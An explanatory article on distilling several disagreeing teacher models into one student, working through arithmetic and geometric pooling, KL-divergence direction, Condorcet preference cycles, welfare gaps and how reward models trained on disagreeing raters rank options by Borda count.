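# Does distilling several disagreeing models produce one coherent agent?

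## What is the question, and what would count as an answer?

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of one or more other networks, its teachers. Its first use was compression, since a small student can do most of what a large teacher does and costs much less to run. Laboratories now also use it to combine models. They train separate specialist models in mathematics, programming and other fields, then distill them into one general model. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten such teachers, according to Hugging Face's overview *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

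Averaging several teacher models usually helps when they disagree about a fact. But they may also disagree about what to favor, such as a blunt answer or a gentle one, or about which of two harms is worse. It is much less obvious what a student network that imitates all of them will favor in those cases. The student might settle into one consistent set of preferences, behave like one teacher on some inputs and like another elsewhere, or pick up a tendency that no teacher had.

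### How distillation works

A network that classifies images computes a score for every possible label. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so they sum to one. These probabilities are the network's output distribution. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat photo to which a teacher assigns 0.72 for "cat", 0.20 for "fox", 0.06 for "dog" and 0.02 for "rabbit". A language model computes the same kind of distribution from the text so far, over a far larger set of options called tokens (words or pieces of words). It writes by picking a token, appending it to the text and computing a new distribution. When a user asks it to choose between option A and option B, the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" express its choice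 as numbers.

Ordinary training uses only the correct label, "cat". Distillation uses all four numbers, the soft targets. The training loss measures how far the student's distribution *q* lies from the teacher's distribution *p*, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k) = H(p, q) − H(p)

H(p, q) = −Σ p_k log q_k is the cross-entropy between the teacher's distribution *p* and the student's distribution *q*, and H(p) is the same sum with *q* replaced by *p*. The student cannot change H(p), so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the divergence by the same amount. The divergence reaches zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly.

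Suppose one student outputs the teacher's four numbers, and another swaps fox and rabbit, outputting 0.72, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.20. With the label alone, both have a loss of −log 0.72, about 0.33, because they give "cat" the same probability. With the soft targets, the cross-entropy is 0.81 for the first and 1.22 for the second, so their divergences from the teacher are 0 and 0.41. Training on the soft targets will therefore raise the second student's probability for fox and lower it for rabbit, even though it already has the label right. Many recipes use a weighted sum of the two losses.

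Distillation grew out of work on ensembles, which average the outputs of several models to get a better answer. *Model compression* (Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) describes compressing ensembles of hundreds or thousands of models into smaller, faster models, with the aim of getting the ensembles' accuracy on devices as small as hearing aids. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name and its usual form. It added a "temperature", a number that divides the scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. For scores of 4, 2 and 0, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the probabilities from 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the unlikely options weigh more in the loss.

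Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition networks from different random starting points. A single network classified 58.9% of short stretches of test audio correctly, the ten networks' averaged predictions reached 61.1%, and one student distilled from the ten reached 60.8%. In another experiment, on handwritten digits, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they adjusted one number, the student's overall bias toward answering "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. The teacher's probabilities for images of other digits had carried enough information about what a 3 looks like. So a student can learn a teacher's behavior on inputs absent from distillation, and what it learns from disagreeing teachers may also affect its answers to questions beyond the ones they disagreed on.

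Distilling several teachers into one student still requires a single target distribution for each input, so some rule has to combine the teachers' distributions. The simplest rule is to average them. The teachers and the rule together form a composite, and each teacher is a member.

### Errors and preferences

The purest case of harmless disagreement is a set of networks that differ only by random seed, the number that fixes their random starting values. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) trained ten networks of the same design on a standard dataset of small images in 100 classes. The networks averaged 71.7% accuracy individually, and averaging their outputs raised this to 76.9%. A student distilled from the group reached 73.7%. The ten networks scored almost equally well but failed on different images,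 and averaging removed some of those failures.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* credits the theorem behind this to the eighteenth-century philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet. If every juror is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right more often than any single juror, and its reliability approaches certainty as the jury grows. For example, if three jurors are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time.

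The theorem applies only to questions that have a right answer. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports how twelve leading models answered more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values. Model families differed systematically in which values they put first. Adding more such models to a jury would bring it closer to the truth about which value should win only if there is such a truth and the models tend to find it. However, where the models disagreed most, they also violated their developers' written rules 5 to 13 times as often, so part of what looks like a difference in values is error or an ambiguous rule.

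Comparing teachers' answers across different questions is a better way to tell whether they disagree because of errors or because they favor different values than asking a teacher the same question again. Errors follow no consistent direction, while a difference in values shifts the answers the same way whenever the same two values conflict. Repeating a question does not separate the two, because a network usually repeats the mistakes that come from its random seed.

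In a small example that isolates the second kind, three teachers choose among three options. For a worried patient, X might be a blunt answer, Y a gentle answer, and Z a referral to a doctor.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | X | Y | Z |
| Teacher B | Y | Z | X |
| Teacher C | Z | X | Y |

The rankings come from a voting problem that Condorcet posed. Each teacher is consistent, none is undecided, and no fact about X, Y and Z would show that one of them has made a mistake. A laboratory trains a student model to imitate all three with equal weight, then asks it to choose between X and Y, between Y and Z, and between Z and X.

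### Three meanings of "coherent"

Researchers use the word for at least three properties, and a student can have some of them without the rest. (To say that a model "prefers" something is shorthand for a pattern in its choices.)

Repeatability means giving the same answer each time the same question is asked. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked a model each question at least 30 times and computed the share of its error that came from variation between attempts. That share grew as models reasoned for longer. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time counts as fully coherent on this measure.

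Cross-context consistency is more demanding because the answers must stay compatible when the wording, topic or setting changes in ways that should not matter. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased factual and mathematical questions for 13 models. They turned off random sampling, which makes a model nearly certain to repeat its answer when the wording stays the same. Even so, the same model gave conflicting answers within up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases, although average accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points. Logical rewrites, such as double negations, can be more disruptive. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent across only 60.3% of the families of reformulations.

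*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) gives the two standard conditions for coherent preferences. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the model prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the model prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z. Choices that meet both conditions fit a single ranking, so we can assign each option a number, called its utility, such that the model always picks the option with the higher number.

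A model could always pick tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea, every day and in every language and phrasing. Its choices would be perfectly repeatable and consistent across contexts, but no ranking would fit them. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, recall the classic argument that such a chooser is exploitable. If it started with a cup of cocoa, it would pay a cent to swap the cocoa for coffee, another to swap the coffee for tea, and a third to swap the tea for cocoa. It would then be back where it started, but three cents poorer.

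Conversely, choices can be consistent within one context but inconsistent across contexts. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares choices between pairs of numbers across 50 near-identical wordings of the question. When the question was which number the model "would put first", only 0.2% of the comparisons contradicted the best-fitting ranking. When it was which number the model would "personally fancy", a third did. Wasson and colleagues had five models judge which of two moral violations was worse. In 26 of 30 sets, swapping the order of the two violations changed either the resulting ranking or the way the choices failed to form one.

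They then averaged each model's answers over all its sets, and four of the five models now looked coherent, with rankings that matched none of the individual sets. This matters for testing a distilled student, because averaging across contexts before the test can produce an order that no single context contains.

Variation between tries is also ambiguous, because a model might follow one ranking with some noise or alternate between several rankings. Chawla and colleagues used an inequality to tell these apart. Under the usual assumptions about noise, a chooser with one ranking that picks X over Y 80% of the time and Y over Z 70% of the time must pick X over Z at least 80% of the time. Seven open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) broke this rule by more than chance would explain in nearly every test, even when the wording and order of the options were fixed. A mixture of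 several coherent rankings often predicted their choices better than one noisy ranking did.

### What each outcome would look like

If the student of A, B and C had unified preferences, it would rank X, Y and Z the same way in every setting. That ranking could be A's or one that no teacher holds, such as X-Z-Y. The natural test is to fit utilities to some of the student's choices and use them to predict the rest. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports such fits for seven language models on four subjects, including animals and countries, with an average accuracy of 94.4% on held-out choices. That accuracy is impressive, but each fit covered only one subject and one way of asking. For a distilled student, the held-out choices should come from topics and wordings not used in the fit. They should also include actions, since the paper's main finding is a gap between the utilities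 that models express and their behavior.

Input-dependent incoherence would show up as two or more rankings, each of which fits the student's answers well on one kind of input. For example, the student might follow teacher A in medical conversations and teacher B in legal ones. Each answer would make sense alone, so the conflict would appear only when answers from both kinds of conversation are compared. The kind of input must also predict which ranking applies. Answers that change when a question is paraphrased are not enough, because this is already common in ordinary language models. The control is a student of the same size distilled from only one of the teachers. If its answers are just as inconsistent, the disagreement between teachers is not the cause.

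A new disposition is a stable tendency in the student that no teacher showed. For example, the student might decline to choose, or always take the first option, when A, B and C never did either. The experimenter has to check that all three teachers lack the tendency on the same inputs, and that it reappears when the training is repeated from other random starts. The single-teacher student is a useful comparison here too, since a small network may behave strangely just because it is small. A unified ranking that no teacher held, like X-Z-Y, would count under both this heading and the first.

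Differences in capability complicate all of these comparisons, because a student with fewer preference cycles than its teachers may just be a more capable model. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measures preference coherence by the probability of a preference cycle, and on one set of questions this probability fell as capability rose across 20 models (a correlation of −0.67).

The same student can also show different outcomes on different topics. It might rank holiday destinations the same way in every conversation, follow teacher A on medicine and teacher B on law, and refuse to discuss wills even though all its teachers discussed them freely. An experimenter who asked only about holidays would conclude that the student was a unified agent.

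## What does the student copy when its teachers disagree?

When Hinton and colleagues proposed distilling a group of networks into one, they allowed the student's target to be either the arithmetic or the geometric mean of the networks' distributions. The two means are almost the same when the networks nearly agree, but they can favor different options when the networks disagree strongly.

Suppose teacher A picks left with probability 0.949, middle with 0.05 and right with 0.001, and teacher B has the same numbers in reverse. Their arithmetic mean is 0.475, 0.05 and 0.475. Their geometric mean is the square root of the product of their probabilities for each option, rescaled so that the results sum to one, which gives about 0.276, 0.448 and 0.276. Each teacher picks middle 5% of the time, and so does a student that matches the arithmetic mean, but a student that matches the geometric mean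 picks it about 45% of the time, more often than either left or right.

Both means are older than distillation. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) calls them linear and geometric pooling and presents them as the two most popular ways to combine several people's degrees of belief. In distillation, the loss function determines which mean the student learns.

### How the loss picks the average

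The KL divergence is not symmetric, so a loss that adds up the student's divergences from its teachers depends on which distribution comes first. Researchers disagree about which order to call "forward" and which "reverse", so it is safer to state the order explicitly. For a given input, let p_i be teacher i's distribution, w_i its weight, and q the student's distribution, where the weights sum to one.

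Take the divergence from the teachers to the student first. Each term is a cross-entropy H(p_i, q) minus a constant H(p_i). Cross-entropy is linear in the teacher's probabilities, so the weighted cross-entropies add up to the cross-entropy with the average teacher:

Σ_i w_i D_KL(p_i ‖ q) = H(p̄, q) − Σ_i w_i H(p_i), where p̄ = Σ_i w_i p_i

The student controls only H(p̄, q), which is lowest when q = p̄. The target is the arithmetic pool.

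In the other direction, the student's probabilities multiply the logs of the teachers' probabilities. Let m_k be the weighted geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities for option k, that is, the product of p_i,k raised to the power w_i. These numbers do not sum to one, so call their total Z and let g_k = m_k / Z. Then

Σ_i w_i D_KL(q ‖ p_i) = Σ_k q_k log q_k − Σ_k q_k log m_k = D_KL(q ‖ g) − log Z

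Z does not depend on the student, so the loss is lowest when q = g, the geometric pool. Abbas (2009) derived both pools this way for panels of human experts in *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools*. *Distill What You Trust* (2026) uses the second identity to replace several teachers with one combined target.

In the example, the average divergence from the teachers to the student is 0.65 if the student outputs the arithmetic pool and 1.06 if it outputs the geometric pool. From the student to the teachers, the average is lower for the geometric pool, at 2.19, than for the arithmetic pool, at 2.60. No student can bring either loss to zero, because no distribution matches both teachers.

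Ordinary distillation on soft targets uses the teacher-to-student direction, and training on text that the teachers wrote does the same in effect. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teachers score it, usually uses the student-to-teacher direction. So two laboratories could describe their method as imitating A and B equally and end up with students that behave very differently.

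### What the two pools do with disagreement

The arithmetic pool is a weighted average, so it cannot give an option a higher probability than the highest one any teacher gives it. If both teachers give middle 5%, the pool also gives it 5%. The geometric mean has the same limit before normalization, when left and right have 0.031 each and middle has 0.05. These add up to only 0.112, so normalization multiplies all three by about nine, which raises middle to about 45%.

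The geometric pool applies the same formula whatever the options are, but whether the middle option is a sensible compromise depends on them. If the options are a cool, a mild and a warm room, the mild one may suit everyone. But if one driver would pass a tree on the left and another would pass it on the right, the middle option is to drive into the tree, and the pool has turned two safe drivers into a dangerous one.

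*DemoPSD* (2026), which mixes a teacher's distribution with the student's own, argues for the geometric mean because it requires an option to have support from both models and, according to the paper, gives a sharper target. Left and right do lose probability here for lack of joint support, but the geometric target is flatter than the arithmetic one. Its entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, is 1.07, compared with 0.86 for the arithmetic pool and a maximum of 1.10 for three options.

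The two pools also treat indifference and opposition differently. In an example from *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026), an expert teacher with 90% of the weight gives one of ten possible responses a probability of 0.99. If a second teacher with the remaining 10% gives all ten the same probability, that response gets 0.90 in the arithmetic pool and 0.98 in the geometric pool. The arithmetic pool draws a tenth of its responses from the indifferent teacher, while in the geometric pool that teacher only slightly weakens the expert's confidence.

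If the second teacher opposes the expert's favorite response, the arithmetic pool still gives that response a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.891. The geometric pool has no such floor, and Di and colleagues prove that even a teacher with very little weight can push a response's probability towards zero. But with a weight of 0.1, the second teacher would have to give the response a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸ before the pool became evenly split. With equal weights, 1% would be enough.

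Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, use the word "veto" for the case in which one member of a geometric pool gives an option a probability of exactly zero. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so language models can approach a veto but never reach it. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, point out how much of a change in one teacher remains under both arithmetic and geometric pooling. If training raises one teacher's probability for some option from 10% to 40% while the other teacher stays at 10%, the arithmetic pool gives the option 25% and the geometric pool at least 20%.

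### From one choice to a whole response

The pools behave differently over a whole response than over a single token. Di and colleagues show that the arithmetic pool of whole responses is equivalent to picking one teacher at random to write all of the text. The teachers' weights therefore change as the text grows, because a teacher that gave the text so far a higher probability gets more weight for the next token. If A and B start with equal weights and the response begins with "left", A's weight rises to 99.9%. The composite then follows one teacher within a response and changes teachers only between responses.

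In *Adaptive Weighting in Knowledge Distillation*, Flouro and Chadwick (2026) describe the classical target as a plain average of the teachers' next-token distributions, with the same weights everywhere. The weights stay the same whichever teacher the earlier tokens came from. After "left", which is teacher A's choice, teacher B still supplies half of the next token's distribution, so a response can start in A's manner and continue in B's. The weights can also vary with the token, the task or the setting. Flouro and Chadwick list conditions that sensible weights should meet, and prove that many weighting schemes meet all of them.

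When the geometric pool is taken over whole responses, the probability of a token depends partly on everything that could follow it, and openings with many roughly equal continuations gain probability. In an example by Di and colleagues, an expert with 90% of the weight opens with token *a* 99% of the time. After *a*, it chooses *a* with probability 0.99 at each step, and after *b*, it chooses between *a* and *b* at random. The other teacher always chooses at random. The composite opens with *a* 98% of the time if responses are one token long and 85% of the time if they are 40 tokens long. At 68 tokens or more, it usually opens with *b*, although the expert almost never does and the other teacher has no preference. Pooling each next-token distribution separately would keep the probability of opening with *a* at 98% for any length.

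### Rules that do not average

Routing gives each input a single teacher. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes routing among specialist teachers, where a function of the query picks the domain specialist that the student imitates. *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) writes the loss as a weighted sum over domains, each with its own prompts and its own specialist. The student never has to match contradictory distributions on the same input unless a prompt appears in two domains' collections. In that case, both specialists enter the loss for that prompt and the target becomes a pool again, with weights that depend on how often each collection contains the prompt.

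Under routing, the targets for different inputs contradict each other where the teachers disagree. If A is the medical teacher and B the legal one, the target is "left" in medical conversations and "right" in legal ones. A student that copied these targets perfectly would be incoherent across inputs without having made any mistake.

In a vote, each teacher votes for the option it gives the highest probability, and the target puts all the probability on the winner. A majority winner needs more than half of the votes, while a plurality winner needs only more votes than any other option. Voting doesn't account for how confident each teacher is. Suppose two teachers favor left over right by 51% to 49% and a third favors right by 99% to 1%. Left wins the vote, although the arithmetic pool gives it only 34%.

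Narang and colleagues wanted rules that pass on only what several teachers share, so that one teacher's quirk does not reach the student. Their minimum rule scores each option by the lowest probability any teacher gives it. Their base-relative minimum compares the teachers with the base model they were all fine-tuned from. If every teacher raised an option's probability, the rule keeps the smallest rise, and if every teacher lowered it, the rule keeps the smallest fall. If the teachers moved it in different directions, the rule uses the base model's probability. Both rules then divide the scores by their total. Narang and colleagues also tested such rules in training, with some success.

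A quorum rule requires a set number of teachers to support an option, rather than all of them. With a quorum of *n*, an option's score is the *n*-th highest probability that any teacher gives it. With a quorum of two, the score is the second-highest, so a high probability from one teacher is not enough to give the option a high score. If a third teacher identical to A joins A and B, a quorum of two reproduces A's distribution exactly.

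For A and B alone, the rules give these targets:

| Rule | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic pool | 0.475 | 0.050 | 0.475 |
| Geometric pool | 0.276 | 0.448 | 0.276 |
| Routing to A | 0.949 | 0.050 | 0.001 |
| Vote | tie | no votes | tie |
| Minimum | 0.019 | 0.962 | 0.019 |
| Base-relative minimum (base model gives each option 1/3) | 0.465 | 0.070 | 0.465 |

The two minimum rules both preserve agreement between the teachers, but they define it differently and so give nearly opposite answers. Under the plain minimum, the teachers share little probability except the 5% that each gives to middle, so middle gets 96%. Under the base-relative minimum, they share a drop in middle from 33% to 5%, so middle stays unlikely.

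### The composite as an agent

Lee and colleagues ask when several agents would gain by acting as one. In their model, an agent is a probability distribution over outcomes, and its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives to that outcome. They define utility this way mainly because training a language model amounts to maximizing the log-probability of its training text. They also draw on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent predicts the outcomes it favors and then acts to bring them about.

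Averaging the members' utilities and applying a softmax to turn the average back into probabilities gives the geometric pool. Teacher A's utilities for left, middle and right are −0.05, −3.00 and −6.91, and B's are the reverse, so the averages are −3.48, −3.00 and −3.48. Middle wins because each teacher gives its last option such a low utility that their shared second choice has the highest average. On any single input, the geometric composite has a utility function of its own, which is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. A weighted sum is also the standard way to add up welfare in economics.

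An arithmetic composite, by contrast, averages the teachers' distributions. Sampling from the average of two distributions is the same as tossing a coin to pick a teacher and then sampling that teacher's answer, which economists call a random dictatorship. Given the same question repeatedly, the composite of A and B outputs left about half the time and right the other half, and it has no ranking of its own beyond that of whichever teacher the coin picks.

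To measure whether a member gains, Lee and colleagues define its welfare gap. With P for the composite's distribution and P_i for the member's own, it is

Δ_i = E_P[log P_i] − E_{P_i}[log P_i] = H(P_i) − H(P) − D_KL(P ‖ P_i)

The first term is the utility that member i expects when the composite chooses, and the second is the utility i expects when it chooses for itself. In the left-middle-right case, each teacher's gap is −3.25 under the arithmetic pool and −3.06 under the geometric pool, so both teachers lose either way. No other rule would let both break even, because each teacher needs its favorite option to have a probability of about 0.95, and left and right cannot both have that.

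In an arithmetic pool, at least one member must lose whenever the members differ. The proof takes the weighted average of the members' gaps. A mixture of different distributions always has more entropy than its members have on average, so the entropy terms add up to a negative number. The divergence terms can only lower the total further. The average gap is therefore negative, so at least one member's gap must be negative.

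Geometric pools have the same problem when there are only two outcomes. If member i gives the first outcome probability x_i and the composite gives it x, the gap is

Δ_i = (x − x_i) log(x_i / (1 − x_i))

The composite's probability x always lies between the two members' probabilities. If the members favor different outcomes, the composite gives each favorite a lower probability than that member does, so both members lose. If they favor the same outcome, the more confident member loses and the less confident one gains. For example, members at 60% and 90% produce a composite at 79%, with a gap of +0.08 for the first member and −0.25 for the second. This two-outcome case is common because many preference tests offer two options at a time.

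With three or more outcomes, every agent in a group can gain. The proof uses a group whose members share a favorite but disagree about rare alternatives. Suppose one agent gives three outcomes the probabilities 0.899, 0.1 and 0.001, and another gives them 0.899, 0.001 and 0.1. The geometric pool is about 0.978, 0.011 and 0.011, so the shared favorite becomes nearly certain and the alternatives that only one agent took seriously almost disappear. Both agents have a gap of +0.13, whereas both would lose 0.23 with the arithmetic pool. Lee and colleagues prove that such groups exist for any number of agents and for any weights that don't give one member all the weight. They also prove that some sets of agents, including A and B, cannot all gain under any positive weights.

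### Is log-probability a utility?

These theorems apply to preferences only if log-probability measures what an agent favors. For a forecast it does not, since a weather model that gives rain a probability of 0.9 does not favor rain. The log score rewards forecasters for accuracy, and training on it teaches a network to predict text well, but this does not imply that the network prefers likely outcomes. Interpreting log-probability as preference is more natural when a model's output is a choice, as in the left-middle-right case, but this interpretation has difficulties there too.

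An answer's probability also depends on its wording. Suppose a model answers a patient with "See a doctor" 30% of the time, "Consult a physician" 30% and "Rest at home" 40%. "Rest at home" has the highest log-probability, although the model recommends a doctor 60% of the time.

Scale is another difficulty, because adding utilities across agents requires a common unit. Using log-probability as that unit treats a teacher's confidence as the strength of its preference. Raising teacher A's temperature from 1 to 2 halves the differences between its log-probabilities, and so halves its influence on the geometric pool, even though A still ranks the options in the same order.

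The most serious problem is that the welfare gap rewards certainty. In the two-outcome example, the member that gives its favorite outcome a 60% probability gains when the composite picks that outcome 79% of the time, and it would gain more at 100%. This makes sense if the 60% reflects noise around a firm preference. But if the model recommends novels and varies its suggestions on purpose, a composite that nearly always names the same novel is worse by the model's own standard.

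The softmax step is also hard to reconcile with the welfare gap, which leaves out entropy. A softmax produces the distribution that maximizes expected utility plus entropy, so an agent that chooses this way acts as if it valued variety. With entropy included, member i's welfare under a composite P is E_P[log P_i] + H(P), which equals −D_KL(P ‖ P_i). This is zero when the composite matches the member and negative otherwise, so on this measure no member ever gains, whatever the pool and however many outcomes there are. The geometric pool then only minimizes the weighted average loss, as the derivation from the student-to-teacher loss already implied.

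The model is also little help in working backward from a finished student to its members. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution without zeros is the geometric pool of some set of distinct members, for any number of members from two up and any weights, as long as at least two members have positive weight. A student distilled from a single teacher would therefore qualify as a composite just as easily as one distilled from ten. They add that these mathematical members need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained network.

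## Can members with coherent preferences combine into an incoherent target?

Three teachers with coherent preferences are enough to produce an incoherent target. In the running example, teacher A ranks the options X-Y-Z, teacher B ranks them Y-Z-X and teacher C ranks them Z-X-Y. If they vote on two options at a time, A and C outvote B to choose X over Y, A and B outvote C to choose Y over Z, and B and C outvote A to choose Z over X. The majority's preferences form a cycle, known as a Condorcet cycle, although no individual teacher's do. Chawla and colleagues trace this observation to Ramon Llull, who preceded Condorcet. They credit Kenneth May with extending it to voters whose choices are partly random, the case that matters for language models.

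### The running example in numbers

Each teacher assigns a utility of 2 to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its last. When offered options *a* and *b*, teacher *i* picks *a* with probability σ(s(u_i(a) − u_i(b))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) and *s* is the sharpness. This is a softmax over the two options with inverse temperature *s*.

Between X and Y, teachers A and C each favor X by one point, and B favors Y by two. The probability of picking X is then:

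| Sharpness | A and C, each | B | Arithmetic pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 0.731 | 0.119 | 0.527 | 0.5 |
| s = 3 | 0.953 | 0.002 | 0.636 | 0.5 |
| Limit of large s | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.5 |

The example is symmetric, so the same numbers hold for Y over Z and for Z over X. The arithmetic pool's preferences therefore form a cycle. The geometric pool is indifferent among all three options, which is coherent but of little help to a user who wants advice.

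B's preference is twice as strong as A's or C's, so the three cancel in utility. They do not cancel in probability, because the logistic curve flattens and doubling the strength of a preference less than doubles its effect on the probability. With t = tanh(s/2), the arithmetic pool's probability is 1/2 + t³/(3(1 + t²)). This is above one half for any positive sharpness, so the cycle never fully disappears.

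How easy the cycle is to detect depends on how the student picks its answers. If it always takes the more likely option, as many evaluations require, the cycle is certain even at s = 1. If it samples each answer according to its probabilities, its three answers form a cycle 25.2% of the time at s = 1 and a third of the time in the limit, compared with 25% for coin tosses. An experimenter who could only sample answers would need about 1,400 per pair to separate 0.527 from 0.5 by two standard errors. Reading the probabilities directly would be much easier. Offering all three options at once would not reveal the cycle, because the pool gives each option a probability of one third.

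The cycle also depends on the teachers' weights. In the limit, it persists as long as no teacher has half the weight, but at s = 1 it disappears once one teacher has more than about 38%.

Only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of three rankings of three options produce a cycle. With ten options and three random rankings, an average of six or seven of the 120 possible triples would be cyclic. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under a standard model of random rankings with at least three people, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of options grows. Teachers fine-tuned from the same base model probably agree much more often than random rankings do, so these results overstate their risk of cycles.

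*Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for cycles in real data by treating measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as "voters" that rank language models on a standard knowledge test. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the test's 57 subjects. However, accuracy and speed conflict almost by design, and a single cycle among all the combinations of measures and models was enough for a subject to count.

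Majorities cannot form a cycle if the teachers differ along only one dimension. For example, they might all place the options on the same scale from gentle to blunt, with each teacher liking an option less the further it is from the teacher's favorite. No teacher would then rank a middle option last. In the running example, every option is some teacher's last choice, so no ordering of the options meets this condition.

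Real teachers may also have cyclic preferences individually. According to *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), earlier studies consistently found that language models' pairwise judgments are often intransitive, especially those of weaker models. So a test for cycles needs the same single-teacher control as a test for input-dependent incoherence.

### Why fixed geometric weights prevent cycles

The geometric pool's indifference in the running example is a special case of a more general result. Suppose that teacher *i* picks option *k*, from whatever set is on offer, with probability proportional to e^u_i(k), with the sharpness already included in u_i. The geometric pool raises each teacher's probability to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. The totals that normalize the teachers' distributions are the same for every option in the set, so they drop out. The pool's probability for *k* is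 proportional to

Π_i e^(w_i u_i(k)) = e^ū(k), where ū(k) = Σ_i w_i u_i(k)

This is how a single agent with utility ū would choose from any number of options. Since ū gives each option one number, the pool's preferences cannot form a cycle.

With equal weights, ū is the same for X, Y and Z. Weights of 0.45 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.45 for C give utilities of 1.35 for X, 0.65 for Y and 1.00 for Z at s = 1. The composite then ranks X first, Z second and Y third. No teacher has this ranking, so a student that learned the target perfectly would show a new disposition without any error in training.

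The proof requires the weights to be the same for every question. Suppose that on each pair, the two teachers that agree get a weight of 0.4 each and the dissenter gets 0.2. At s = 1, the weighted average difference in utility between X and Y is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the pool picks X over Y with probability 0.60. The same happens on the other two pairs, so the geometric pool now has a cycle, and a stronger one than the arithmetic pool had with equal weights. A rule that discounts outliers on each question would produce this cycle, even though it may look sensible on any single question.

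Varying the teachers' weights, even only by topic, can make the composite incoherent across inputs, much as routing does. Coherence also requires each teacher's sharpness to stay fixed across topics, because a teacher that is unusually confident about medicine has more influence there even if its assigned weight doesn't change.

### A student that scores and a student that chooses

A student can copy a preference cycle only if it can represent one. A language model that answers "X or Y?" reads both options together, and nothing in its design forces that answer to be consistent with its answers to "Y or Z?" and "Z or X?". It can therefore learn separately to choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

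A reward model, which developers use to train chatbots on human preferences, is a network that reads one response at a time and outputs a score. It cannot represent a Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, because X would have to score higher than itself. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* also proves the converse, that a reward model can represent any majority preferences without such a cycle.

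Developers usually fit these scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring *a* to *b* is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where *r* is the score. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the cyclic target from the running example gives X, Y and Z equal scores. Its average divergence from the target is only 0.0015 at s = 1 and 0.057 in the limit, so a developer watching the loss could easily miss that the cycle has disappeared.

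*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that a reward model trained on annotators who disagree learns to rank options by Borda count. In an election, this rule gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. For a reward model, an option's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to another option. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, a model flexible enough to give any option any score, and a small penalty on large scores.

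Under this loss, raising an option's score raises its predicted win rate against every rival. Apart from the small penalty, training stops when each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Options that win more often overall therefore end up with higher scores, even if they lose particular matchups.

Suppose that teacher A has 60% of the weight and ranks the options X-Y-Z, while teacher B has 40% and ranks them Y-Z-X. Each teacher almost always chooses the option it ranks higher. X then beats Y and Z about 60% of the time each, for an average win rate of about 60%. Y beats X only about 40% of the time but almost always beats Z, so its average is about 70%. A student that scores options will favor Y, while a student that answers each pair separately and takes the likelier option will choose X over Y. If the laboratory dropped Z from the training data, the scoring student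 would also favor X, even though both teachers still ranked X and Y as before.

Borda counts can also fail to reflect how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Their mild preference wins, although the information matters far more to the minority. The paper also proves that no method can always recover average utility from choices between two options, because those choices don't record how strong each preference was.

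Their main experiment on language models comes close to combining two disagreeing teachers in one scorer. The data came from human raters who compared some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The researchers trained one reward model on each kind of comparison and a third on both. They then tested all three on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

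| Training data | Scored the harmful response higher | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

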